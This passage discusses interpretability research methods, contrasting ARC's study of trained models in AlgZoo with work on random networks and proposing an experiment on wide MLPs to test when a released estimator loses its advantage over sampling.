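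Researchers could also study trained models from the start, as ARC did with *AlgZoo*. ARC argues there that interpretability researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding very complex ones. Studying trained models avoids the risk of perfecting methods that only work on random weights. But a failure is hard to interpret when training is only one of several possible causes, as with the 432-weight model.

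Wide MLPs trained with feature learning are the best way to isolate the effect of training, because they can keep Gaussian inputs and a shape that suits cumulant methods while training aligns the layers. Theorists have shown that, in the limit of infinite width, the neurons in a network with one hidden layer behave like independent draws from a distribution that changes during training. This resembles ARC's idea of advice that describes a new distribution for the weights. A test on wide MLPs would need at least two hidden layers, because the existing method is already exact for one hidden layer with Gaussian inputs.

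Much of the code for such a test already exists, because 504aldo released the Phase 2 estimator under an open license. A researcher could train networks of width 1,024 with 16 hidden layers under the maximal-update scaling, and save the weights after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. Comparing the estimator with sampling at each point, across many training seeds, would show when the estimator loses its 200-fold advantage. Repeating the comparison with lazy training would help separate the effect of learned features from the effect of weight changes alone. If the advantage disappeared within a few steps, ARC would gain much more from a way to represent what those steps had added than from further improvements on random networks.
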